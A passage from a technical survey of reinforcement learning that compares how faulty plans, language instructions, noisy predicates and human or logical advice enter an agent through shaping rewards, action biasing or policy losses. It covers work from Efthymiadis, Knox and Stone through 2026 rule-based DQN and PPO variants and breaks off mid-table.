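Efthymiadis and colleagues fixed ε at 0.1 and gave the agent four actions, so the chance of taking a particular action at random was 0.025 per step. If discovering a better route takes five particular actions in a row, and the agent's current estimates favor returning to the old route at each step, the agent must take all five at random. The chance of that is 0.025⁵, or about 1 in 100 million per attempt. With one attempt per episode, the agent would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the route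 during the whole experiment.

Lowering ε during training makes late discoveries even rarer. Grzes and Kudenko's agents had eight actions, so the chance of taking three particular actions in a row at random was about 5 in 100,000 when ε was 0.3 and about 2 in a billion once it had fallen to 0.01. A correct plan can lead the agent to the right route while ε is still high, but with a wrong plan it may spend that period on the wrong route.

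Episodes in the flag maze also end as soon as the agent reaches the goal, even with only one flag, which adds to the problem. The agent completes short routes often and may settle on one before it learns that longer ones are better.

An unsuitable offset in the potential is a less likely explanation. In the 2016 experiments, all Q-values started at zero and the task gave no reward before the goal. Under Müller and Kudenko's formula, the potential needs no shift in this case.

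### Revising a plan during training

Efthymiadis and colleagues also trained agents that could correct the plan. An agent starts with a list of all the flags in the plan and gives each one a confidence value:

confidence = episodes in which the agent found the flag / episodes in which it didn't

The agent marks a flag for checking when this ratio falls below 0.3, which means it has found the flag in fewer than about 23 percent of episodes. A low ratio could mean that the flag doesn't exist or just that the agent hasn't learned to reach it, so the agent searches before it changes the plan.

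When the agent next enters the room where the flag should be, it stops following its policy and starts a depth-first search. It tries every action once in every square it can reach in that room. When it has tried all the actions in its current square, or has left the room, it jumps back to the last square with an untried action. If it finds the flag, it resets the confidence value and continues as before. Otherwise, it deletes the flag from its knowledge and the planner computes a new plan. The agent does not update its Q-values during the search, so the search affects learning only through the corrected plan.

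In the example with the imaginary flag C, the agent would search room C and delete the flag. The new plan has only four steps after the start: go to room A, take flag A, return to hall A, and go to room D. Each step now raises the potential, including taking flag A, which earned nothing under the old plan.

Flags missing from the plan are easier to handle. In the 2013 paper, an agent that finds one adds it to its knowledge and computes a new plan. After a few hundred episodes, agents that revised their plans performed about as well as agents with a correct plan, for both types of fault.

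This strongly suggests that the faulty plan held the other agents back, since the learner and its settings were otherwise the same. However, the 2016 paper didn't include an agent without shaping, so its results don't show whether keeping the faulty plan was worse than having no plan.

The method also relies on properties of this maze. The agent can jump back to an earlier square only because it is running in a simulator, and it needs to try each action only once because actions always have the same result. The flags don't depend on each other, so the agent can delete one without changing the rest of its knowledge. By contrast, if an agent wrongly deleted the key in DoorKey, the planner would have no way to open the door.

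### The dispute over plan-based shaping and ASGRL

Another approach is to keep the faulty plan but learn several ways to carry out each step. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, call their version Approximate Symbolic-Model Guided Reinforcement Learning, or ASGRL. It first extracts landmarks from the planning model. These are facts that must become true in every valid plan, such as "the robot has a key". For each landmark it trains several policies, called skills, and encourages them to reach the landmark in different ways. A skill that reaches the landmark earns:

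reward = 1 + α · log p(z | s)

Here s is the state in which the skill ended, and p(z | s) is the share of visits to that state that came from skill z. If no other skill ends there, the share is 1 and the reward is 1. If two skills both fetch the nearest key and end in the same state equally often, the share is 0.5. With α = 0.5, each gets a reward of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so one of them would get a higher reward by fetching a different key. A separate learner, the meta-controller, then chooses which skills to combine and learns which key opens the door.

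Guan and colleagues guarantee that the advice won't prevent the agent from reaching the goal, given enough exploration, if at least one successful route establishes the facts in the order the model allows. They tested ASGRL with incomplete models of three tasks:

- In Household, a robot must fetch the right key, recharge and open a door. In one version, the expert believed that any key would work. In the other, the model left out the key and the charging station.
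- In MineCraft, the agent needed several pieces of wood to build a ladder, but the model required only one.
- In Mario, the agent had to collect two keys from a lower level. The model left out one key and a tube leading down, and it sent the agent both down and up a ladder that broke after one use.

With ten seeds per method, ASGRL solved every task with a high success rate, while all the other methods failed, including potential-based shaping with Φ set to the number of landmarks reached. Guan and colleagues also gave complete, correct models to ASGRL and two other methods that divide the task into subtasks, and all three succeeded every time. They didn't report this test for shaping, so it isn't clear whether the faulty models caused shaping to fail.

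Müller and colleagues replied that plan-based shaping can match ASGRL if the designer implements the potential correctly, by setting it to zero at the end of every episode and capping it at the goal reward. They tested this with tabular Q-learning in four settings, using ten runs of up to 500,000 steps. They also compared a linear potential, which counts plan steps, with their exponential one.

| Task and fault in the plan | Q-learning without a plan | ASGRL | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
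|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario: missing key and tube, harmful use of the ladder | Did well | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better |
| Household: any key may open a door | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable than Q-learning | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and faster than linear |
| Household with ten useless extra steps | As above | Slightly slower than with the shorter plan | Never succeeded | Highest success rate |
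| Minecraft: impossible order of steps | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | One run, unreliably | All ten runs reliable after 150,000 steps |

The results show that shaping can work even when the plan is faulty. Müller and colleagues also changed how the agents explored, so the results don't establish that a badly implemented potential caused the earlier failure.

In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the shaping and Q-learning agents multiplied ε by 0.995 after every episode, so ε would fall from 1 to 0.05 in about 600 episodes even if the agent never reached the goal. An ASGRL skill multiplied its own ε by 0.95, but only after reaching its landmark, so ε took 59 successes to fall to 0.05. Müller and colleagues gave every method schedules for ε and the learning rate that depended on success.

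Plain Q-learning did well in Mario with the new schedule, after failing on that task in the earlier study. Q-learning uses no potential, so the corrected potential can't explain that improvement. The schedule could also account for much of the improvement in shaping. Müller and colleagues did not test the corrected potential with the old schedule or the old potential with the new one, so their results can't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the correction.

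The evidence for shaping itself is better in Household, where the potential helped all the agents succeed, while Q-learning was reliable in only 40 percent of runs under the same schedule. Household had two locked doors here but one in the version pictured in the 2022 paper, so this wasn't an exact repeat of that experiment.

Whether shaping matches ASGRL also depends on the potential. The linear version matched it in Mario and Household but failed with the long plans. In Minecraft, the plan required four pieces of wood, then three planks and two sticks, although the agent could carry only one of each item. The exponential potential worked there because the agent could skip steps and still earn reward for later ones. ASGRL's failure in this test was predictable because no successful route followed the plan's order, so its guarantee didn't apply.

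Guan and colleagues gave ASGRL's meta-controller a plain bonus of one point for every subgoal it reached, even a useless one. Müller and colleagues found that in Household, ASGRL completed as many subgoals as possible and didn't learn to leave out the useless ones. An agent whose extra reward comes from a potential gains nothing overall from those steps and can learn to skip them.

### Rewards for partial matches

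Partial matches are hard to avoid when instructions are in ordinary language. A neural network that compares an instruction with an agent's behaviour usually outputs a degree of similarity, so partly correct behaviour can still earn some reward. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) measured the effect of these partial rewards in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, using three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and instructions from game forums.

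Huang and colleagues trained one reward model on 5,000 labelled clips of the game. They also wrote three simulated reward models that compared the agent's actions and states directly with the correct ones. Because these models made no recognition errors, the researchers could change only the reward rule. The strict rule gave a reward only for full matches in the right order. Another gave half the reward for partial matches in the right order, and a third also dropped the order requirement.

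Most of the agents combined PPO with random network distillation (RND), a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table gives the area under the learning curve (AUC) and the solve rate:

| Agent | AUC | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | All runs failed | 0% |
| PPO, full matches only | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO + RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO + RND, full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO + RND, partial matches in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
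| PPO + RND, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| PPO + RND, trained reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Rewarding partial matches reduced the AUC by about two-thirds compared with PPO and RND alone. Ignoring the order of the instructions was even worse. In one room, the agent had to fetch a key and return to a door near the start. The last instruction was to walk left to the door, and the agent kept collecting the reward for doing so without first getting the key.

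Huang and colleagues explain the slowdown with a formula for how PPO-like methods update their policies. The pull towards successful behaviour grows with the difference between the average returns of successful and partly correct behaviour. If success returns 1, raising the return for partial matches from 0 to 0.5 reduces this difference from 1 to 0.5. The partial rewards also pull the policy in a direction that may not lead towards the goal.

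Leaving out intermediate steps had no significant effect on learning speed. The agents could apparently work out the missing steps themselves. When the instructions described only the places to reach, with no detail about actions, learning was slower and varied more between runs.

The strict rule barely helped agents that already had RND (0.608 versus 0.550, not statistically significant). Even perfect instructions can restrict an agent to one route. In one room, the instructions were to climb down a ladder, but an agent without them learned to jump from the cliff instead.

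Partial credit looks more harmful in some comparisons than in others. Plain PPO failed in every run, while PPO with RND and partial credit in the right order solved 73.3 percent. Huang and colleagues didn't test partial credit with PPO alone, so it might still help an agent that explores poorly. In the easiest room, agents with language rewards learned faster than agents with only PPO and RND.

These experiments also do not test potential-based shaping itself. Huang and colleagues describe language rewards as potential-based in theory, but in their experiments they limited the reward to values between 0 and 1. This removed the negative rewards that potential-based shaping requires, so in practice the agents received plain bonuses.

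### Predicates that are detected wrongly

An agent that uses a reward machine also needs to know which state the machine is in. If it receives the wrong state, it may act as though it had finished a step that it hasn't started. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in tasks where the reward machine defined the goal itself.

In the mining task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It receives a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.05 for each move, and visiting the depot ends the episode. The robot can't tell for certain whether it has found gold. It has only an estimated probability for each square that it contains gold.

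One way to use these probabilities is thresholding, which treats anything with a probability of at least 0.5 as true. This worked well when the errors were small, but failed once an error pushed a square's probability across the threshold. If thresholding wrongly marks the robot as having gold, the robot will go to the depot and end the episode with nothing.

Another option is to keep a running probability and treat every observation as independent. If a square has a 0.3 probability of containing gold, then after five digs there, the calculated probability of having gold is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. The true probability is still 0.3, because either every dig in that square produces gold or none does. Li and colleagues found that agents often exploited this error by digging repeatedly in the same place. A method that accounted for the dependence between digs was much more robust, but it is hard to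 apply outside small tasks with a table of states.

The same error can occur without any action. In the kitchen task, a robot must make sure three chores are done, and each has a one in three chance of already being done at the start. The robot can't see which ones remain until it enters the kitchen. If it treats every step as a new observation, it calculates a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that the dishes are clean after t steps outside. After ten steps, this probability is 0.98, although nobody has washed anything.

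If a designer used that probability as a potential, the robot would earn shaping reward for waiting outside. The second step would raise the potential from 0.33 to 0.56, for a reward of 0.99 × 0.56 − 0.33 ≈ 0.22. After ten steps, washing the dishes could earn only about 0.01 more. The best policy would remain the same under the usual conditions of the invariance theorem, but the robot would get its early rewards mostly for waiting.

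When the estimate determines the goal or replaces information the agent needs, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. In another task, a car must not cross an intersection when the light is red, but it can't see the light while driving backwards. If the light is usually green, thresholding always classifies the unseen light as green, so the agent has an incentive to reverse through the intersection instead of waiting.

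Li and colleagues estimate the machine state directly by training a recurrent neural network to predict the probability of each state from everything the agent has seen and done. Over eight runs in image-based versions of the kitchen and traffic tasks, agents with this network learned about as well as agents that received the true state. Thresholding failed completely in the traffic task, as did independent updating in the kitchen task. The network learns from examples labelled with the true machine state, so the designer still needs a reliable way to ground the predicates during training.

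## Earlier comparisons of shaping with biased action choice

Some deep-learning methods from 2026 use logical rules to bias the choice of actions instead of the reward. Researchers had already compared these two approaches by 2010, using feedback from human trainers.

### One model of human feedback, eight uses

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, started with a trainer who watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. A program fits a model H(s, a) to these signals. The model predicts the feedback for any action in any state, on a scale from −1 to 1, and then stays fixed while a second agent learns from the task's own reward. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of giving H to this agent, including these four:

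- added reward: the agent learns from r + βH(s, a), which is a plain bonus
- added Q-value: the agent uses Q(s, a) + βH(s, a) both to choose actions and to update its estimates
- action biasing: the agent uses Q(s, a) + βH(s, a) to choose actions, but updates Q(s, a) alone
- control sharing: with probability β the agent takes the action with the highest H, and otherwise it chooses as usual

The weight β falls by 2 percent after every episode, except for the added Q-value, where it stays constant.

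A case in which the model is wrong shows how these methods differ. Suppose two actions both end the episode, with "left" worth 0.4 and "right" worth 0.3. The agent already knows this, but H is 0 for left and 1 for right. With β starting at 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1:

- With an added reward, the agent keeps choosing left until random exploration has made it try right about seven times. Its estimate for right then passes 0.4 and it switches. Once β has fallen, the agent still has to unlearn the bonus.
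- With an added Q-value, right scores 0.5 and the agent switches at once. Each try lowers that score towards 0.3, so the agent goes back to left after seven tries.
- With action biasing, the agent also switches at once. It goes back to left when β drops below 0.1, after 35 episodes, and has nothing to unlearn because its Q-values were correct throughout.
- With control sharing, the agent takes right on about one step in five at first, and less often as β falls.

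If the model is right and the agent's estimates are wrong, the immediate switch is an advantage. An added reward can't influence the agent until it has tried the action.

Knox and Stone tested all eight methods in Mountain Car with SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that also updates the estimates for earlier steps. They used two models from a group of 19 trainers, the best one and one of average quality. They ran each method at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run, and reported results for the best of several weights.

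Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run with both models, followed by control sharing. The added reward also beat plain SARSA(λ). Knox and Stone show the gaps only in charts that span 25 steps per episode, so the methods that helped were within 25 steps of each other in episodes of roughly 100 steps. Faster learning doesn't fully explain the advantage. Even after 1,000 episodes, plain SARSA(λ) took about 99 to 103 steps per episode, and almost all the methods that had reached a better final level in 500 episodes remained ahead of it.

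One of the other methods turned H into a potential by setting Φ(s) to the highest H of any action in the state. It had the least influence of the eight methods. Taking the maximum discards most of the trainer's feedback. If the trainer rates accelerating right at 0.8 in one state and accelerating left at 0.8 in another, both states have a potential of 0.8, and the agent learns nothing about which way to accelerate. Knox and Stone suggest that human feedback mostly ranks the actions within a state and contains little information about which states are better. The formula also left out the discount factor, so it matches the potential-based form exactly only for a learner that doesn't discount.

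The starting Q-values mattered too. Plain SARSA(λ) did best with starting values of 0, which are optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. Nearly all the methods that used H did better with starting values of about −120. When the values start at 0, every action the agent tries loses value, so following the advice soon makes the recommended actions look worse than the ones it hasn't tried.

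### Four uses, two tasks

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the comparison for the four methods listed above and added the Cart Pole task. They used at least 40 runs of 500 episodes per condition in Mountain Car, and runs of 150 episodes in Cart Pole. A method counted as a full success only if it beat both plain SARSA(λ) and an agent that simply followed H, in both total reward and final performance.

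| Method | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, but beat H only at the end | No significant difference from SARSA(λ) |
| Added Q-value | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, but beat H only at the end | Full success, but significantly worse than the two methods below |
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |

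Action biasing and control sharing also did better than the other methods when Knox and Stone varied the weight β. This matters because a designer rarely knows the right weight in advance. They concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it changed the updates. As in 2010, they reported the sizes of the differences only in charts.

The method they called reward shaping is a plain bonus, but potential-based shaping was in the comparison under another name. With an added Q-value, the error that drives each update is:

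r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + βH(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)]

If we write Φ for βH and rearrange, this becomes:

r + [γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)] + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first bracket is a potential-based shaping reward whose potential depends on the action. The agent also adds the potential back when it chooses an action, as an action-dependent potential requires. This form of potential-based shaping therefore ranked below action biasing and above the plain bonus. One likely reason it ranked below action biasing is that experience quickly overwrites the advice, as in the example with seven tries. That helps only when the advice is bad, and the trainers' advice here was mostly good.

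The added reward was also at a disadvantage because H resembles a Q-value more than a reward. A trainer judges an action by its long-term effects, so an agent that receives H as a reward on every step counts those effects repeatedly. In Mountain Car, if H is 1 for every action on a good route and β is 1, the bonus cancels the −1 per step and the agent has no incentive to reach the goal quickly. A logical rule such as "open the door when you hold the key" applies only at a few moments, so it would cause less of this double counting. It would also give action biasing much less guidance than H, which rates every action in every state.

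In another experiment, a trainer could step in while the agent was learning. The program raised β in situations similar to those where the trainer had recently given feedback and let it fall elsewhere. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than SARSA(λ), but the experiment had only three runs per condition and did not include a shaping agent.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

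Designers often find it easier to write an extra reward than a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), a method meant to accept any extra reward without changing the best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in its proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*.

Let R⁺(s, a) be the designer's extra reward. A DPBA agent learns a potential Φ(s, a) alongside its Q-values, by moving it a little at each step towards:

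−R⁺(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

The agent then receives the shaping reward F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), using each potential's value at the time of the visit. Once Φ has settled, it equals the average of the expression above. Substituting that into F gives R⁺(s, a) on average, so in the long run the agent receives the extra reward the designer wrote.

Here too, the agent must add the potential Φ back to the shaped Q-values before choosing an action. The original proof used Φ's starting value for this correction, so if Φ starts at zero, the agent adds nothing and picks the action with the highest shaped Q-value. Behboudian and colleagues show that the starting value is correct only for the first state and action of training. After that, the agent must add the current Φ, and without this correction it is learning from a plain bonus.

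The test used a grid of 2 × 2 cells with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal, and advice that added a reward of 1 for each step away from the goal. An agent next to the goal gets 1 by entering it. If it steps away and comes back forever, it gets 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10, so the extra reward makes looping the better choice. Over 50 runs, the DPBA agents did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration, but agents with the corrected formula found it.

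When the advice rewarded steps towards the goal, corrected DPBA learned more slowly than Sarsa without advice. The first step of training shows why. Suppose all values start at zero and the agent takes a recommended action that earns no task reward. The shaping reward is also zero, so the Q-value doesn't change. But with a learning rate of 0.1, Φ for that action falls to −0.1. The agent chooses by Q + Φ, so the recommended action now scores −0.1 while untried actions still score 0. The correction changes before the shaping reward offsets it, so the agent avoids the actions the advice favours.

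### Fading the bias to zero

Behboudian and colleagues therefore left the reward alone. Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), learns ordinary Q-values from the task's reward and a separate value A(s, a), which estimates the discounted total of future advice rewards. When the agent isn't exploring at random, it chooses the action with the highest:

Q(s, a) + βA(s, a)

The weight β starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. From then on the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner and converges to the best policy under the same conditions. PIES differs from action biasing mainly in that A looks ahead, so an action can score highly because it leads to a state where the agent can follow more advice.

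On the small grid, PIES found the best policy with both good and bad advice, but good advice saved little time because plain Sarsa also learned the task within a few episodes. Behboudian and colleagues then tested good advice in two larger tasks. In a 20 × 20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. In Cart Pole, it gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. PIES learned faster than both plain Sarsa and the corrected version of DPBA in each task, over 50 runs on the grid and 30 on Cart Pole.

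The results for bad advice come only from the four-cell grid, and the schedule there depended on knowing that the advice was bad, because the best setting was C = 5 for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice. A designer with a faulty rule usually doesn't know it is faulty. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the same objection to the fixed schedule, which can waste experience on bad advice and make too little use of good advice.

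The comparison with shaping was also narrow. The published learning curves for PIES omit the original DPBA, which had sped up learning in both larger tasks when the advice was good, despite its faulty guarantee. They also omit an ordinary fixed potential. On the 20 × 20 grid, the advice "go right or down" translates directly into a potential equal to the number of columns and rows the agent has advanced from the start.

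### Temporal-logic advice that only directs exploration

In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) wrote advice as temporal logic formulas, such as "eventually be at the key, and after that eventually be at the door". They used these formulas to decide which parts of a grid the agent explores first.

Their learner is a variant of R-MAX, which builds a model of the environment and marks each combination of state and action as known once the agent has tried it often enough. Ordinary R-MAX assumes that unknown combinations give the maximum reward, so in practice it heads for the nearest one. The variant heads for the unknown combination that seems closest to making progress on the advice. It works in three steps:

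1. A program translates the formula into automata.
2. For each state and action, a distance estimate gives the number of moves to the next useful event. If the key is three squares to the right, moving right scores 2 and any other move scores 4, even if there is a wall in between. For "A and B" the program takes the larger estimate, and for "A or B" the smaller.
3. The agent plans a route to the unknown combination with the lowest score. It avoids actions that seem certain to violate the advice, unless no other unknown combinations are within reach.

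An agent that has already broken a rule such as "always avoid nails" continues to receive that advice for the rest of the episode.

The advice therefore changes the order of exploration but not its extent. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment the agent eventually finds the best policy whatever the advice, because it keeps exploring until it has tried every combination it can reach.

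They tested misleading advice on a grid of 25 × 50 squares. The agent lost 1 point for each move and 10 for stepping on nails, and earned 1,000 for reaching the door with the key. One formula told the agent to visit every nail. Over 20 trials, the typical agent with this advice started out worse than agents with better advice but still converged to the best policy. The SARSA agents in the flag maze, by contrast, didn't recover from a plan with imaginary flags. Much of that difference is probably due to how the agents explored. An R-MAX agent deliberately tries actions it hasn't tried before instead of depending on lucky random ones, and in a deterministic grid one try is enough to learn what an action does.

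Correct advice also delayed finding the best policy. Agents told to fetch the key, or to fetch the key and then go to the door, soon found a policy that did so. But R-MAX without advice reached the best policy sooner, despite starting badly. The shortest route that satisfied the advice ran over nails, and the advised agents explored along it before they looked for one with fewer nails.

Advice only to fetch keys and go to doors failed in a harder test with ten random maps, each a row of four rooms, and five trials per map. Falling into a hole carried a penalty of 1,000 and ended the episode. Within 50,000 steps, agents given this advice never reached the last door, because they always fell into a hole first. Agents without advice never reached it either. Agents advised to avoid holes and nails did better, and agents given both kinds of advice did best. The study has no shaping agent, so it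 can't show whether the same formulas would have worked better or worse as rewards.

### Shaping added to reward-machine learners

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues added their value-iteration potential to three learners, and it helped in some of the experiments.

The first is an ordinary learner that observes the machine state. The second, called CRM, also trains on what would have happened in every other machine state. If the agent reaches the office without coffee, an ordinary learner learns only that this step earns nothing. CRM also learns that the same step would have completed the task if the agent had been carrying coffee. The third, HRM, trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them.

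| Task | Learner's values | Runs | Effect of adding shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, four tasks | Table | 60 | Helped the ordinary learner and CRM, harmed HRM |
| Crafting grid | Table | 60, on ten maps | Helped the ordinary learner and CRM, but not HRM |
| Moving coloured balls, ten tasks at once | Neural network | 20, on ten maps | Harmed all three |
| Simulated running robot | Neural network | 20 per task | No overall benefit |

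The paper summarizes this as a benefit in discrete tasks and none in continuous ones. But the discrete tasks also used tables and the continuous ones used neural networks, so either difference could be responsible. The potential tested also rewards the agent for waiting and differs little between stages, so the results don't show how a better one would have done.

CRM beat the ordinary learner in every experiment, so the same automaton helped without changing the reward or the choice of actions. But CRM needed much more computing time. On the ten tasks with coloured balls, a run took about 23 hours with CRM and about 3 hours with the ordinary learner, with or without shaping. If the learner can easily gather more experience but computing time is limited, shaping can still be the better choice.

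### How far these designs isolate the point of entry

Knox and Stone's experiments come closest to a controlled comparison of adding a reward and biasing action choice. Both methods used the same model, learner and fading schedule, and each used its best weight from a range. Action biasing performed better with both an average trainer and the best one. This is fairly good evidence that knowledge about which action to take works better for biasing action choice than as a plain bonus, at least for SARSA(λ) in two small control tasks. None of the trainers gave deliberately wrong advice, so the experiments don't test which method recovers better from it.

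The case against potentials over states is weaker, because an action bias requires a ranking of the actions in each state, while a state potential requires a ranking of the states themselves. Knox and Stone started with a ranking of actions and lost most of that information when they converted it into a ranking of states. Toro Icarte and colleagues had advice about events, such as reaching the key, and needed an extra distance estimate to turn it into a preference between moves. A designer could have used that estimate in a potential too, so a fair comparison would give it to both agents or to neither.

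Behboudian and colleagues compared PIES, a bias that fades, with a shaping method that doesn't, and they chose the speed of fading to suit the advice. PIES recovers from bad advice because the weight on the advice reaches zero, but a designer can also fade out a plain reward bonus, as Knox and Stone did. To separate the effect of fading from the effect of whether advice enters through the reward or through action choice, an experiment would need to fade the same advice at the same rate in both methods, and set that rate before anyone knows whether the advice is right.

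## Deep learning comparisons of 2026: rules in exploration, values and policies

In 2026, researchers at the University of Verona studied Knox and Stone's question using neural networks and logical rules. Veronese and colleagues added rules to DQN in January, and Murari and colleagues added them to PPO in April. In both papers, the best agents used the rules to choose actions or to update the policy, and mostly outperformed agents that received rule-based rewards. Veronese and colleagues conclude that adding rewards is inefficient, but this conclusion depends on which rewards the comparison agents received.

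### How SR-DQN uses rules

In SR-DQN (DQN with symbolic reasoning), a logic program checks at every step which rules apply and returns the set of actions they recommend. The agent explores with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value, as in ordinary DQN, but the rules influence both choices.

When the agent explores, each action gets a weight:

w(a) = ρ if the rules recommend a, and 1 − ρ otherwise

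The agent picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. The parameter ρ is the designer's degree of trust in the rules. With five actions, one of them recommended, and ρ = 0.8, the recommended action has weight 0.8 and the other four have weight 0.2 each. The recommended action's probability is then 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, up from 0.2 under ordinary exploration, while each of the others falls to 0.125. If the rules recommend nothing, the agent picks at random as usual. ρ must stay below 1, because at 1 an exploring agent would take only recommended actions, as under an action mask.

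When the agent exploits, it multiplies each Q-value by a factor before comparing them:

rescaled value = Q(s, a) × (1 + ε · w(a))

With ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the factor is 1.24 for recommended actions and 1.06 for the others. If the recommended action has a Q-value of 0.50 and another action has 0.55, the rescaled values are 0.62 and 0.58, so the agent follows the rule. The network still trains on ordinary DQN updates, so the rescaling doesn't change what the agent learns from a given step. In this respect, SR-DQN resembles Knox and Stone's action biasing.

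However, action biasing adds a term to the Q-value, whereas SR-DQN multiplies it, and multiplication has the opposite of the intended effect when Q-values are negative. Suppose the recommended action has a Q-value of −0.50 and the other has −0.55. Rescaling changes these to −0.62 and −0.58, so the agent switches from the recommended action to the other. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, such as Mountain Car, this rescaling would steer the agent away from the advice. The tasks in the paper have no negative rewards, so the problem can arise there only when the network's estimates are wrong.

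Rescaling also leaves a Q-value of zero unchanged. Before the first success, accurate estimates would all be zero, so any useful guidance has to come from the exploration bias.

### A fade that stops early

ε starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to a final value, which weakens both uses of the rules. Veronese and colleagues argue that this fade protects the agent from imperfect rules. In their office tasks, ε fell to 0.05 within the first tenth of training. In DoorKey, it stopped at 0.3 after three-tenths of training, so the rules kept their influence until the end.

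At ε = 0.3, a recommended action is chosen whenever its Q-value is more than about 85 percent of the highest one (1.06/1.24). This is a strong preference, because most mistakes in a grid waste only a few steps, and with γ = 0.99, an action that wastes one step has a Q-value only about 1 percent below the best.

Suppose the pickup rule applies whenever the matching key is in view. When the key is across the room, a well-trained network would assign picking up 99 percent of the value of walking forward. After rescaling, the useless pickup scores 0.99 × 1.24 = 1.23 against 1.06 for walking. The agent would repeat it whenever it wasn't exploring, even with accurate Q-values. ε would have to fall below about 0.017 before the agent chose to walk.

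SR-DQN did well in DoorKey, so its rules probably didn't recommend useless actions this often. The rules' influence never faded out completely, so the good results can't come from the agent learning to act without them. The method depended on rules that were correct, or didn't apply, in most states.

### Results for SR-DQN

The first test was OfficeWorld, a 9 × 12 grid in which an agent runs errands without stepping on decorations. Veronese and colleagues took rules from simple errands and reused them in two harder ones. Under the rules for delivering coffee, the agent should go to the coffee and then to the office. One harder errand also requires the agent to bring the mail, so going to the office is the wrong next step when it has coffee but no mail. The other adds a third room to a patrol of two.

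SR-DQN had the highest average return by the end of both errands. The reward-machine baseline, a DQN agent with extra rewards for progress through an automaton, learned more slowly, reached a lower return and varied more between runs.

The DoorKey rules came from a 5 × 5 grid with one key. On an 8 × 8 grid with one key, all three methods did about equally well. With two or four keys, SR-DQN clearly beat both baselines, and its average return was more than twice that of DQN. On a 16 × 16 grid with one or two keys, SR-DQN was the only method to reach an acceptable return. Veronese and colleagues left out the 16 × 16 grid with four keys because every method did poorly there.

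Good advice helps more when there are more keys, because an agent that picks up one of four at random gets the wrong one three times out of four and can't put it down again.

To find out which part of SR-DQN mattered, Veronese and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 8 × 8 grid with four keys:

- Rescaling the Q-values without biasing exploration did almost as well as the full method.
- Biasing exploration without rescaling gave a smaller improvement over DQN, but the fastest growth at the very start.
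- Values of ρ at or below 0.5 did worse, and so did values close to 1.
- Lowering the final ε and reaching it sooner reduced performance significantly, while a final ε that was too high made the policy unstable.

The early advantage of the exploration bias makes sense, since rescaling needs Q-values that already contain some information. Veronese and colleagues attribute the poor results at low ρ to the rules having too little influence. This is correct at ρ = 0.5, where all actions get the same weight, but below 0.5 the agent avoids the actions the rules recommend.

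The result for ε is harder to interpret because lowering ε both weakens the rules and reduces ordinary random exploration. An agent that has to find one key among four might need more exploration with or without rules, and this test can't separate the two effects.

### Two ways to put rules into PPO

PPO has no separate exploration step to bias, so Murari and colleagues tried two other points of entry.

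The first, H-PPO-Product, changes the probabilities from which the agent samples actions. It multiplies the probability of each recommended action by 1 + λε, then rescales all probabilities so that they add up to 1. λ is the designer's trust in the rules, at most 1, and ε falls to zero during training. The factor is never more than 2. If five actions each have a probability of 0.2 and one is doubled to 0.4, the total becomes 1.2, so rescaling gives that action a final probability of 0.4/1.2, or one-third.

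This is a smaller increase than SR-DQN's, from 0.2 to 0.5, but it applies on every step, and its effect builds up over a sequence. The chance of taking two particular recommended actions when they are needed rises from 1 in 25 to 1 in 9. The increase also depends on what the network has learned. If the policy has reduced an action's probability to 0.01, the rules can raise it only to about 0.02. Experience can therefore outweigh a bad rule even before the fade is complete, but it also becomes hard for a good rule to restore an action that the policy has learned to avoid.

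The second method, H-PPO-SymLoss, leaves sampling alone and adds a term to the loss. It first turns the rules into a reference policy, using the same kind of weights as SR-DQN. With five actions, one recommendation and a trust level of 0.8, the reference policy gives the recommended action a probability of 0.5 and each other action 0.125. The added term then compares the agent's policy with this reference:

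ratio = agent's probability of the action / reference probability of the action

PPO already uses a ratio of this kind, with the agent's earlier policy as the reference. It multiplies the ratio by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. It limits, or clips, the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 so that a single update can't change the policy too much. Murari and colleagues keep the formula and change only the reference.

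Suppose the agent still gives every action a probability of 0.2. The added term then has these effects:

| Action | Ratio | If it turned out better than expected | If it turned out worse |
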